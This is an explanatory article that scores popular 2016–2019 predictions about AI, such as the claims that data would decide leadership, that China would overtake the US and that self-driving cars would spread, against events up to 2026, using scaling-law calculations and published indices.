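# How well popular late-2010s predictions about AI held up

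## What was predicted between 2016 and 2019, and how to score it

Between 2016 and 2019, artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject for company boards, governments and bestselling books, and a few predictions about it reached a wide public. Forecasters said that whoever held the most data would lead the field, that China would overtake the United States in AI, that machines would take over certain kinds of jobs before others, and that self-driving cars would be in ordinary use within a few years. Enough time has passed to compare these four claims with events up to December 2026. Few of the people who made them said exactly what would count as success, so the comparison takes some care.

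### What "AI" meant at the time

The confidence of those years came largely from deep learning. A deep-learning program is a neural network, made of many layers of simple connected units. During training, a computer adjusts the network's internal numbers until it gives good answers. In the early 2010s, these networks became much better at recognising speech and images. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Business Review collection, Davenport, Brynjolfsson and colleagues chart the error rate of image-recognition algorithms against the human rate from 2010 to 2016, with a caption describing the machines' "real strides".

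Nearly all the commercial use relied on supervised learning, which means training a program on examples that already carry the right answer. Andrew Ng had led the Google Brain research team and then ran AI at the Chinese search company Baidu. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) described for business readers a program that learns to get from an input A to a simple response B, for instance from a recording to its transcript. The program needs a great many pairs of A and B, known as labelled data. Ng estimated that a photo tagger needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recogniser needed tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio. In an interview, CXOTalk's *Andrew Ng Explains Enterprise AI Strategy*, he attributed 99% of AI's recent economic value to supervised learning. McKinsey's *What AI can and can't do yet for your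 business* listed the work of labelling data first among the technology's limitations. Internet companies had less difficulty, because their users label data for free whenever they click on an advert or ignore it.

In March 2016, a match of the board game Go brought AI to the attention of the general public. AlphaGo, a program built by the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul and beat him by four games to one. DeepMind had not expected to win so clearly. Google reported that tens of millions of people in China watched the games live. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that the win came a decade before many experts had thought possible.

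Only part of AlphaGo's training followed the commercial recipe of supervised learning on labelled data. Google's *AlphaGo* explains that the engineers first trained the program on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it could predict the human move 57% of the time, against a previous record of 44%. They then had AlphaGo play thousands of games against itself and adjust its connections by trial and error. This method, called reinforcement learning, uses a great deal of computing power and no human answers. So part of the strength of the period's best-known AI result already came from a method that didn't need labelled data.

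### Who made the predictions

Kai-Fu Lee is the central figure because his 2018 book *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order* covers all four subjects. Lee, a Taiwan-born computer scientist who trained at Carnegie Mellon, ran Google's business in China and then became one of the country's leading venture capitalists, so he was an investor in the industry whose rise he forecast. *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Chandler, 2018) summarizes his thesis that AI had moved from an age of discovery, which rewards brilliant researchers, to an age of implementation, which rewards competent engineers with a lot of data, and that China would therefore lead within a decade.

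Ng reached a similar audience with his advice on which tasks companies could automate. The predictions about cars came mostly from manufacturers and analysts. Tesla, Elon Musk's car company, announced that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. RethinkX, a think tank, forecast in 2017 that the number of passenger vehicles on American roads would fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030. Other forecasts were more cautious. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published sceptical predictions with dates attached and has kept a public scorecard of them. Academics surveyed AI researchers about when machines would reach various milestones.

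### Which claims qualify

A claim qualifies for scoring if it was made between 2016 and 2019, circulated widely, and was specific enough to check. These conditions are hard to do without, but they skew the sample.

A sample of famous predictions will make forecasters look somewhat rasher than they were, because bold predictions circulate more widely and retelling strips out qualifications. In June 2016 the research firm IHS Automotive forecast several thousand autonomous vehicles on the road by about 2020 and almost 21 million by 2035. SiliconANGLE put the larger number in its headline, *21 million self-driving vehicles to hit the road by 2035, IHS says* (2016). Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read the original sources of many early AI forecasts and concluded that later writers commonly exaggerate the hype in the best-known ones (Muehlhauser 2016). Herbert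 Simon, a founder of the field, is notorious for having written in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and in services that depend on meeting face to face.

Vague predictions are hard to score. Ng's rule of thumb for executives was that AI can "probably" automate, now or in the "near future", any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. One of his examples was deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. The advice was useful, but "typical", "probably" and "near future" are imprecise, so a defender could reinterpret any of them to save the claim. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes the same problem in older forecasts. A 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" sometime between 1972 and 1988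 gave no level of accuracy, whereas anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. So the share of four famous claims that proved right is a poor guide to how good forecasters of the period were in general.

### Criteria and verdicts

A prediction's resolution criterion is the observable fact that settles whether it came true. A good criterion specifies what to count, the threshold, the date and where to look up the answer. Even for a precise forecast, the answer can be hard to look up. Muehlhauser cites a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000, but the two available sources disagreed and one of them counted from age 15. The consultancy PwC's estimate that AI would add about $16 trillion to world output by 2030, which Lee repeated, is even harder to check because someone would first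 have to separate AI's contribution from other causes of economic growth.

Given a criterion, five verdicts cover the cases.

| Verdict | When it applies to a claim that something will happen by a stated year |
|---|---|
| Right | It happened by about that year |
| Right but later than said | The year passed without it, but it had happened by December 2026 |
| Right but sooner than said | It happened well ahead of the stated year |
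| Wrong | The year passed and it had still not happened by December 2026, or the opposite happened |
| Still open | The year lies ahead and nothing has yet settled the matter |

An expert who in 2016 expected a Go program to beat the world's best in about ten years was right, but AlphaGo did it sooner than predicted. RethinkX's forecast for 2030 is still open because that year has not arrived, which doesn't imply that the forecast is likely to come true. "Right but later than said" is a generous verdict and should include the length of the delay, since a forecast of three years is little help to a company that hired or invested based on it if the wait turns out to be ten. A claim with no date is even safer for its author because it can never be scored as late.

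### How one sentence earns different verdicts

One widely read prediction from those years was that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. The figure came from the news site Business Insider. The World Economic Forum (2017) repeated it without a definition, and Stanford Magazine used it in the headline *In Two Years, There Could Be 10 Million Self-Driving Cars*. According to Courtney (2016), in *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road*, Business Insider defined a self-driving car as any car that could accelerate, brake and steer "with limited or no driver interaction", which included cars with the driver-assistance features that Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and Infiniti were already selling.

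On that definition, the forecast was right if "by 2020" means by the end of that year. The analyst firm Canalys, in *Level 2 autonomous driving Q4 2020 and full year 2020* (2021), counted 11.2 million cars sold in 2020 with Level 2 features, which can steer and control speed in some conditions while the driver watches the road throughout. If "by 2020" means by the start of the year, the verdict may instead be "right but later than said". Canalys reported growth of 78% over 2019, which implies sales of about 6.3 million in 2019, so the total at the start of 2020 depends on how many such cars people had bought before 2019.

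But most readers surely pictured a car with nobody driving it. (Canalys itself warned that its 11.2 million "are not self-driving cars".) In October 2020 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. Bloomberg News, in *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020), called it the first company to offer paid trips with empty front seats, and reported a fleet of just over 300 minivans in an area of roughly 50 square miles. The forecast of 10 million cars was more than 30,000 times the size of that fleet. Nobody has put 10 million driverless cars on the road since, so on this reading the forecast was wrong.

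Business Insider had not made the stricter claim, since its analysts did not expect large numbers of truly driverless cars until well after 2020. It is fairest to judge each prediction by its author's definitions, where the author gave any, and to score the popular version separately, because that is the version most people acted on.

### Capability, deployment and economic effect

Part of the confusion over cars comes from mixing up three things a prediction can be about. Capability is what a system can do in a test, deployment is how widely people use it, and economic effect is what that use does to output and jobs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They note that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who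 expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

Waymo's history shows that the stages can be years apart. The company carried its first passenger on a public road in a car without a driver in 2015, which demonstrated the capability, at least for one trip. Its chief executive, John Krafcik, told reporters that it then took two years to get three cars running driverless in Phoenix at the same time, and another year to get to a hundred. Waymo (2020) reported that 5–10% of its rides in 2020, before the public opening, were driverless. At the pre-pandemic rate of a little over 1,000 trips a week, that is about 50 to 100 driverless trips a week, far too few to visibly affect drivers' employment. There was therefore a case both for saying in 2015 that driverless cars had arrived and for saying that taxi drivers had nothing to fear before 2020.

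The gap between a capability and its economic effect varies in length. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories in which productivity gains trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, but they also note that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A forecaster who correctly predicts a capability can therefore still predict its economic effect far too early or too late.

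### Forecasts with a probability attached

When a forecaster states a probability, the Brier score can measure accuracy more finely than the five verdicts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a driverless taxi service will open to the public by the end of 2020. The score is 0.2² = 0.04 if the service opens by then and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so 0.25 is a minimum standard to beat.

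Because the errors are squared, forecasters who exaggerate or understate their confidence should expect a worse score. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

Most popular claims of the period can't be given a Brier score because they were made without a probability. Reading "will" as 100% would produce a score of either 0 or 1 and assume a certainty the forecaster may never have felt. Assigning a percentage to "probably" is no better, since people use such words for widely different degrees of confidence. As Muehlhauser observes, a forecaster who is right half the time has done very differently if the stated confidence was 90% than if it was 50%. Even scores based on stated probabilities are hard to compare across subjects, because sport and the weather provide far more data to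 forecast from than new social movements do.

### Right for another reason

A prediction can also come true without showing that the argument for it was right. Sometimes people help bring about a forecast because they believe it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, which chip companies adopted as a shared timetable and worked to meet. Other predictions come true for a different reason than the one given. Lee (2018), in *The Four Waves of A.I.*, argued that many routine jobs would disappear because AI could perform single tasks with superhuman accuracy and most jobs consist of a single task. Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, reports that Lee, by then the founder of the AI company 01.AI, thought large language models (programs trained on huge quantities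 of text) and the agents built from them had advanced faster than he predicted. These systems can handle many kinds of task. If they cause the job losses Lee forecast, they will do so through the kind of broad ability for which he wrote in 2018 that there were "no known engineering paths".

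## The claim that data would decide who leads in AI

Of the four popular claims, the one about data had the most research behind it, and two of the others drew on it. Lee expected China to overtake the United States partly because China had more internet users, and Tesla's admirers expected recordings from its customers' cars to give it a lead in self-driving.

The Economist's *The world's most valuable resource is no longer oil, but data* (2017) supplied the slogan by calling data "the oil of the digital era". The magazine worried about the market power of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, which together made over $25 billion in net profit in the first quarter of that year. It had argued against breaking such companies up, but it thought that antitrust rules from the age of oil no longer suited firms whose power came from data.

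In his book *AI Superpowers*, Lee applied the comparison to AI, calling data the new oil and China the new Saudi Arabia. Five years later, in an interview also titled *AI Superpowers*, Evdaimon (2023) asked him whether he still believed this. Lee stood by the point about data, which he called "the fuel for any company to get ahead".

### The argument

Put together from its best-known advocates, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

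1. The key algorithms are public, so nobody can stay ahead by keeping better ones secret.
2. Competent engineers can apply them, and extra brilliance adds little.
3. Accuracy keeps improving as the training data grows.
4. A more accurate product attracts more users, who supply more data.
5. So whoever holds the most user data will lead.

Lee told IEEE Spectrum that the algorithms were "pretty well known to many practitioners" and that what mattered now was speed, execution, capital and access to a lot of data. He explained his idea of an "age of implementation" in a passage of his book quoted on the site Quotewise. He argued that successful deep learning needs computing power, technical talent and data, but that above a certain threshold, more talent brings diminishing returns, and an average engineer with far more data can beat the world's leading experts.

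*AI Transformation Playbook* (Ng, 2018), a guide for executives, uses web search to explain the link between users and data. A search company sees which links people click after each query and uses the clicks to improve its results. Better results attract more users, who produce more clicks. Ng called this loop the "Virtuous Circle of AI" and thought competitors would find it hard to break into.

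Ng was more careful than most people who repeated the idea. He wrote that useful systems could need as few as 100 examples or as many as 100 million. He had also seen chief executives overspend on collecting low-value data, and even buy a company for its data and then find the data useless.

Researchers could test in a laboratory whether accuracy grows with data, but no experiment of the period examined competition between companies. It therefore makes sense to score the claim about accuracy separately from the conclusion that data would decide who leads.

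### The experiments of 2017

For years, vision researchers had trained their networks on ImageNet, a public collection of about a million labelled pictures. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tried a private Google collection of 300 million. An algorithm had labelled the pictures using signals from the web, including feedback from users, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. Lee and Ng had this kind of data in mind.

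The researchers trained a network on the big collection, adapted it to other tasks and compared it with a network that had started from ImageNet. On COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, the score rose from 34.3 to 36.7, or to 37.4 when the network learned from both collections. The 2.4-point gain from using 250 times as many pictures works out to about one point for each tenfold increase. When the researchers trained on samples of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures, performance also grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase gave a similar gain. They wrote that "modest performance improvements are still possible for exponential increases of the data". They suspected that the benefit was larger than their figures showed, because they had based their training settings on experience with much smaller collections.

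A team at Baidu looked at more kinds of task. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger slices of a dataset, chose the best model size for each slice and measured the error on examples that the network had not seen. Once a slice was big enough for the network to do better than guessing, the error followed a power law:

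error = α × m^(−β)

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant for the task, and the exponent β determines how quickly the error falls as data is added. Each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage for a given task, but the exponents differed widely between tasks. The last two columns below are calculated from the exponents and assume that the curve continues.

| Task | Exponent β | Cut in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
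|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% | about 36,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 19% | about 1,600 times as much |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% | about 225 times as much |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | about 10 times as much |
| Image classification | 0.309 | 51% | about 9 times as much |

The tasks don't all use the same measure of error, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, as data grew, error fell fastest in speech and image recognition, the most prominent commercial uses of AI at the time, and slowest in predicting text, which later became the basis of the most capable models.

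Hestness and colleagues found a power law and thought it curious that Google's researchers had reported a logarithmic relationship. Both relationships imply diminishing returns from more data, and they are hard to tell apart when the exponent is small, because m^(−β), where m is the amount of training data, is then close to 1 − β × ln(m) over a limited range.

The claim was right if it meant that more data makes models better. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that training on a private collection of nearly 3 billion labelled images produced a better model than training on a collection of 300 million, even before training had covered 300 million images. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a review, notes that other researchers also found logarithmic gains from more data, using Instagram pictures with hashtags as labels.

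### From "more data helps" to "the most data wins"

The leap to the conclusion was much weaker, and some of the reasons were already visible in 2017.

Diminishing returns turn a big lead in data into a smaller lead in accuracy. If a company had three times as much data as its rival and everything else were equal, its error rate would be about 29% lower with the exponent for image classification. Its error in predicting the next word would be only 7% lower.

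A rival can make up a gap of that size with a better method. Hestness and colleagues found that better designs lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. This partly supports Lee, since adding data still reduced error at the same rate. But on a shallow curve, it takes a lot more data to match even a small drop in error. When the team trained its character-predicting models with a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers), the error fell by about 5%. Getting the same improvement from data alone would have required about 70% more data.

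Both teams also ran short of computing power before they ran out of data. The Baidu experiments took about 50 years of processor time, and the largest models often didn't fit into the processors' memory. Sun and colleagues needed two months on 50 processors to go through their pictures four times. In their tests, a 50-layer network gained 1.9 points from the extra pictures and a 152-layer network gained 3, so a company with plenty of data but too few chips could not have taken full advantage of the data.

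In *Review of AI Superpowers*, the economist Preston McAfee, who had worked at Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, agreed with Lee about web search. People keep looking for new songs and videos, and the company that receives the most queries notices first. But McAfee pointed out that some data loses its value much faster than other data. A labelled photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge is nearly as useful after fifty years, while the half-life of news data is less than a day. Where data lasts, a latecomer can gradually collect enough of it, and having more is unlikely to be decisive. McAfee also found it ironic that a book about the power of data used no data to make its forecasts.

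Ng himself later emphasised how much companies could do with little data. In Fortune (2020), he wrote that businesses outside Silicon Valley would have to adapt techniques that the internet giants had developed for billions of users. In Fortune (2022), he advised adding a few examples of the cases a system handles badly, which improves it faster than adding more of what it already does well.

### Language models and public text

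All of this assumed supervised learning. A language model doesn't need anyone to label its training text, because it learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), which the text already contains. Any web page can therefore serve as training material, and a company can collect web pages without having any users.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens, most of them from the public web. The company had no search engine or social network to supply private user data. If such data had been decisive, OpenAI should not have been able to compete.

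Lee's book allows a fairly clean test because, by McAfee's summary, it names seven companies that dominated AI: Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. All seven had user data on a scale that no start-up could match. Google has since built some of the best general-purpose models, but so have OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Neither was on the list. Facebook's owner, Meta, has billions of users but has not held the lead.

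If the claim means that privately held user data is the decisive advantage, it was wrong for general-purpose models. The field's leaders got ahead in the years after 2018 without that advantage. Lee gave no date, so a defender could say the claim will still come true, but he was describing what mattered in 2018.

The seven companies kept their advantage in capital and computing power. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, and all three supplied the start-ups with computing power. Lee had also mentioned capital to IEEE Spectrum, and it has held up better than data as an advantage.

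His premise about public algorithms was true when he wrote. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, in 2017. The premise became less true as the commercial stakes rose. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and most details of how it was trained.

### What ten times the data is worth

For language models it is possible to put a price on data, because researchers have fitted scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. The best known comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula:

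L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The terms with N and D are the loss added by limited model size and limited training data, respectively.

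Training compute, C, is about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

The original constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. The DeepMind researchers had averaged the errors in their fit instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early, and rounding the constants for publication added further error. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

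A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the same as DeepMind's Chinchilla, has a size penalty of 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 ≈ 0.081 and a data penalty of 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 0.075. Its loss is therefore 1.8172 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.974.

Multiplying the data by ten while keeping the model's size fixed shrinks the data penalty by a factor of 10^0.3658 ≈ 2.32, to 0.032. The size penalty doesn't change, and the loss falls to 1.931. This run also takes ten times the compute, because the model has to process ten times as many tokens. With the same compute, a developer could instead multiply both size and data by √10 ≈ 3.16, which would lower the size and data penalties to 0.055 and 0.049, and the loss to 1.921.

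| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 |
| Ten times the data | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.931 |
| Ten times the size | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.929 |
| About 3.16 times both | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.921 |

The differences look tiny because E, which better training can't remove, makes up most of the loss. Extra data alone removes 27% of the rest, and the balanced run removes 34%. The estimate of E is uncertain by about 0.03, which is more than the gaps between the three larger runs, but E is the same in every row, so it cancels out when the rows are compared.

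Ten times the data and ten times the model size improve a model by almost the same amount, so data has no special status. The advantage of increasing both, rather than data alone, grows with scale. With 100 times the compute, a balanced run reaches a loss of 1.886 (lower is better), while a 70-billion-parameter model could never get below 1.899, even with unlimited text.

The formula is only an approximation. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new one that, on one collection of training runs, cuts the errors in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds and to larger datasets by more than half. It does only slightly better on the most distant predictions. But the practical advice has survived. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that DeepMind's conclusions depend little on the details of the analysis.

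The history of this formula counts against the premise that competent engineers are enough. Researchers at OpenAI had earlier suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times the data. Laboratories followed that advice and trained models with hundreds of billions of parameters on around 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the error to a training setting that the OpenAI researchers had kept fixed, which made short training runs look less effective than they could be. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, more than seven points above Gopher.

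Chinchilla is fair evidence that data mattered, since the leading laboratories had been using too little of it. But expert researchers found the problem, and DeepMind could fix it without collecting click data from large numbers of users.

### Computing power as the rival explanation

Some people argued at the time that computing power mattered most. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's Law, would have produced only a sevenfold increase. OpenAI called compute a key component of progress and thought that, as long as the trend continued, people should prepare for systems far beyond those of the day.

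Nobody could have kept up that pace for long. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing more than elevenfold each year. If chips become about 40% better value annually, spending still has to rise around eightfold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would grow from $1 million to over $4 billion in four years. Less than two months after OpenAI published, Carey (2018) questioned how long the growth could last in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. From 2012 to 2022, the doubling time was closer to six months, which still multiplies compute more than fourfold a year.

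So anyone who extended OpenAI's line at its original slope was wrong. The advice was still right, because compute kept growing very fast and systems far beyond the capabilities of 2018 arrived.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more broadly in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), drawing on 70 years of research, that general methods that use computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook hand-written knowledge of words and sounds, and deep learning went further in the same direction. Sutton argued that researchers plan as if computing power will stay the same, so they build in knowledge that helps for the length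 of a project but becomes obsolete as computation gets cheaper.

Sutton gave no dates, but the prediction implied by his essay deserves the verdict "right". Language models rely on a general method and vast amounts of computation, and they displaced many systems that specialists had built for single tasks such as translation. But Sutton overstated his case when he called computation "the only thing that matters in the long run". In the scaling law, a bigger model trained on the same text still improves, but limited data holds back its performance however large it gets. Sutton also hoped for programs that make discoveries as people do and opposed building in what people have already discovered, whereas language models start by learning an enormous amount of what people have already discovered.

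Computing power was a better guide than data to who would lead in AI, partly because money can buy it. Chips were scarce, but a start-up with enough money could rent them from Microsoft or Amazon, whereas it couldn't rent ten years of Google's search logs.

### What limits progress now

In a scaling law, the larger penalty indicates what would help a model most. The table applies the corrected formula to four well-known models. The sizes and token counts for Meta's Llama 3 come from the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The constants describe DeepMind's training text, so the results for other companies' models are rough.

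| Model | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Data penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 1.7 | 0.059 | 0.132 |
| Gopher (280 billion) | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 1,875 | 0.173 | 0.032 |

GPT-3 and Gopher had too little training text for their size. Meta deliberately trained the small Llama 3 on so much text that the model's size became the main constraint. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, about 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users also has to pay to run the model, and a small model with extra training is cheaper to run.

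Large models will eventually use up the public text. Training a model with N parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, so the text needed grows with the square root of compute, and 100 times the compute requires ten times the text. Estimates of the usable stock centre on a few hundred trillion tokens. If it is 300 trillion, that is enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters at that ratio, using 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. This is about 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute, so there is still some room to grow. But Llama 3 had already used 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the assumed stock, for a model with only 8 billion parameters. Much of the rest is repetitive or badly written, though developers can train on good text more than once.

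Developers have found several ways to get data that nobody has published. One is to have existing models write synthetic data, such as textbook-style explanations or worked solutions, and filter out the bad examples. This works best when developers can check the examples independently, since otherwise a new model learns the old one's errors.

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model tries a mathematics problem or a piece of code many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that this training had raised one model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, without any human-written solutions to imitate. AlphaGo's games against itself used the same principle. Where a program can check the results, a company with enough computing power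 can produce its own training data, which undermines the idea that data is a natural resource that some companies own and others lack.

No automatic checker exists for a good legal argument or a sensible treatment plan, so companies pay lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write examples, set problems and grade answers. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that organises this kind of labour. Labelled data has become valuable again, but it now comes in smaller quantities from paid experts, not free from ordinary users as Lee had expected.

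The bottleneck now varies with the task. Computing power and the supply of sufficiently hard problems limit progress on tasks where a program can check the answer, while good data is still scarce and expensive for tasks that only an expert can judge.

### Where private data still gives an advantage

The original argument holds up best in products that depend on what people want at the moment, such as recommendation feeds and search engines, where user data has been a major advantage. A video app such as ByteDance's TikTok learns from every clip that a viewer finishes or skips, and a competitor can't find those records on the web. Tastes change quickly, so old data loses its value and a rival needs a comparable flow of new data to catch up. This is much the loop that Ng described, and McAfee accepted that it applied to search.

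Owners of text now also charge for it. When the discussion site Reddit was preparing to go public in 2024, it disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total. Publishers have made similar agreements, and many websites now block the programs that collect training text. As public text becomes harder to get, exclusive archives should become more valuable. So far, however, AI companies have spent much less on licences than on chips, and sellers generally license their text to more than one buyer.

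People who use a chatbot or coding assistant generate data about which answers they accept and where the model goes wrong, on the kind of work that cannot be checked automatically. An established company can learn from millions of these corrections, which a newcomer does not have. If this feedback turns out to improve models substantially, Ng's loop could still entrench today's leaders. But it would not explain how they became leaders, since OpenAI and Anthropic had to build good models before they had many users to learn from.

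## The forecast that China would overtake the United States

People who expected China to lead in AI pointed to its user data, engineers, start-ups and government. Several of them named a year when they expected it to happen.

### The dates

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for AI. The targets below come from DigiChina's translation, *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). At the time, 1 trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion.

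| Year | Target for China's standing | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in "some technologies and applications" | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

These were goals for officials and companies, not forecasts, and the 2025 goal was fairly modest. The State Council conceded in the same document that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips and had far too few top researchers.

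Most Americans who heard about the plan heard a stronger version of it. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Alphabet, summarized the plan at a conference on AI and security in November 2017. The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address* (2017), shows that he was describing the Chinese government's goals when he said that China would catch up by 2020 and that "by 2025 they will be better than us". *Defense One* ran the headline *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). When an audience member asked for his own view, Schmidt assumed that the American lead would last for the next five years and that the two countries would then "possibly" be level. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then.

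In the speech *Five Ways AI Will Put China Ahead*, Kai-Fu Lee (2021) recalled predicting three years earlier that China would catch up around 2023 "in terms of realizing industrial value". He judged that his predictions were already coming true. His evidence included the market value of ByteDance and the delivery company Meituan, the use of AI in finance, and the growing number of good Chinese research papers.

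### Lee's four grounds and Ding's objection

Lee gave four reasons for his date: China had talented scientists and students, a huge market that produced data and new business models, a government that supported the industry, and start-ups hardened by fierce competition. He did not list chips, although he mentioned that China had some "hard technology bottlenecks" to overcome.

Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already tried to measure the balance between the two countries in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). He split AI development into four drivers, found one or more indicators for each, and worked out each country's share of the world total. He then averaged the four results with equal weights.

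| Driver | Main indicators | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of chip production, funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Share of mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | Share of AI experts and of papers at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Companies | Share of AI firms and of investment in them | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | | 17 | 33 |

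So China had about half the AI capability of the United States and was ahead only in data. Some people, including a senior executive at Baidu, thought data would outweigh everything else. Ding used the index to test this. If data counts *w* times as much as each other driver, the two countries are equal when 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6, which gives *w* ≈ 5.2. (Ding wrote "over four times", which is correct but understates his result.) Nobody had offered evidence for a weight near that large, and experience since then suggests that user data deserved less weight than the index gave it.

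The index was crude, as Ding acknowledged. Phone users are a rough stand-in for data, and estimates of investment varied widely. One source put funding at $2.6 billion for Chinese AI firms and $17.2 billion for American ones, while another put it at $9.6 billion and $14.8 billion. The index also described the years 2015 to 2017, so it can't be judged as a forecast. But it did identify hardware as China's weakest driver. Chinese factories met less than 13% of the country's demand for chips, and Ding thought catching up in AI hardware might take a long time, "if it happens at all".

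### Papers, patents, people and money

China has since overtaken the United States on some of these measures. The Washington think tank ITIF (2024) found that China published the most AI research papers, although American papers attracted more citations and more often involved companies. China has a larger lead in patents, with about 70% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Patent counts are a poor guide to technical strength, though, because Chinese universities and local governments have long rewarded people for filing patents.

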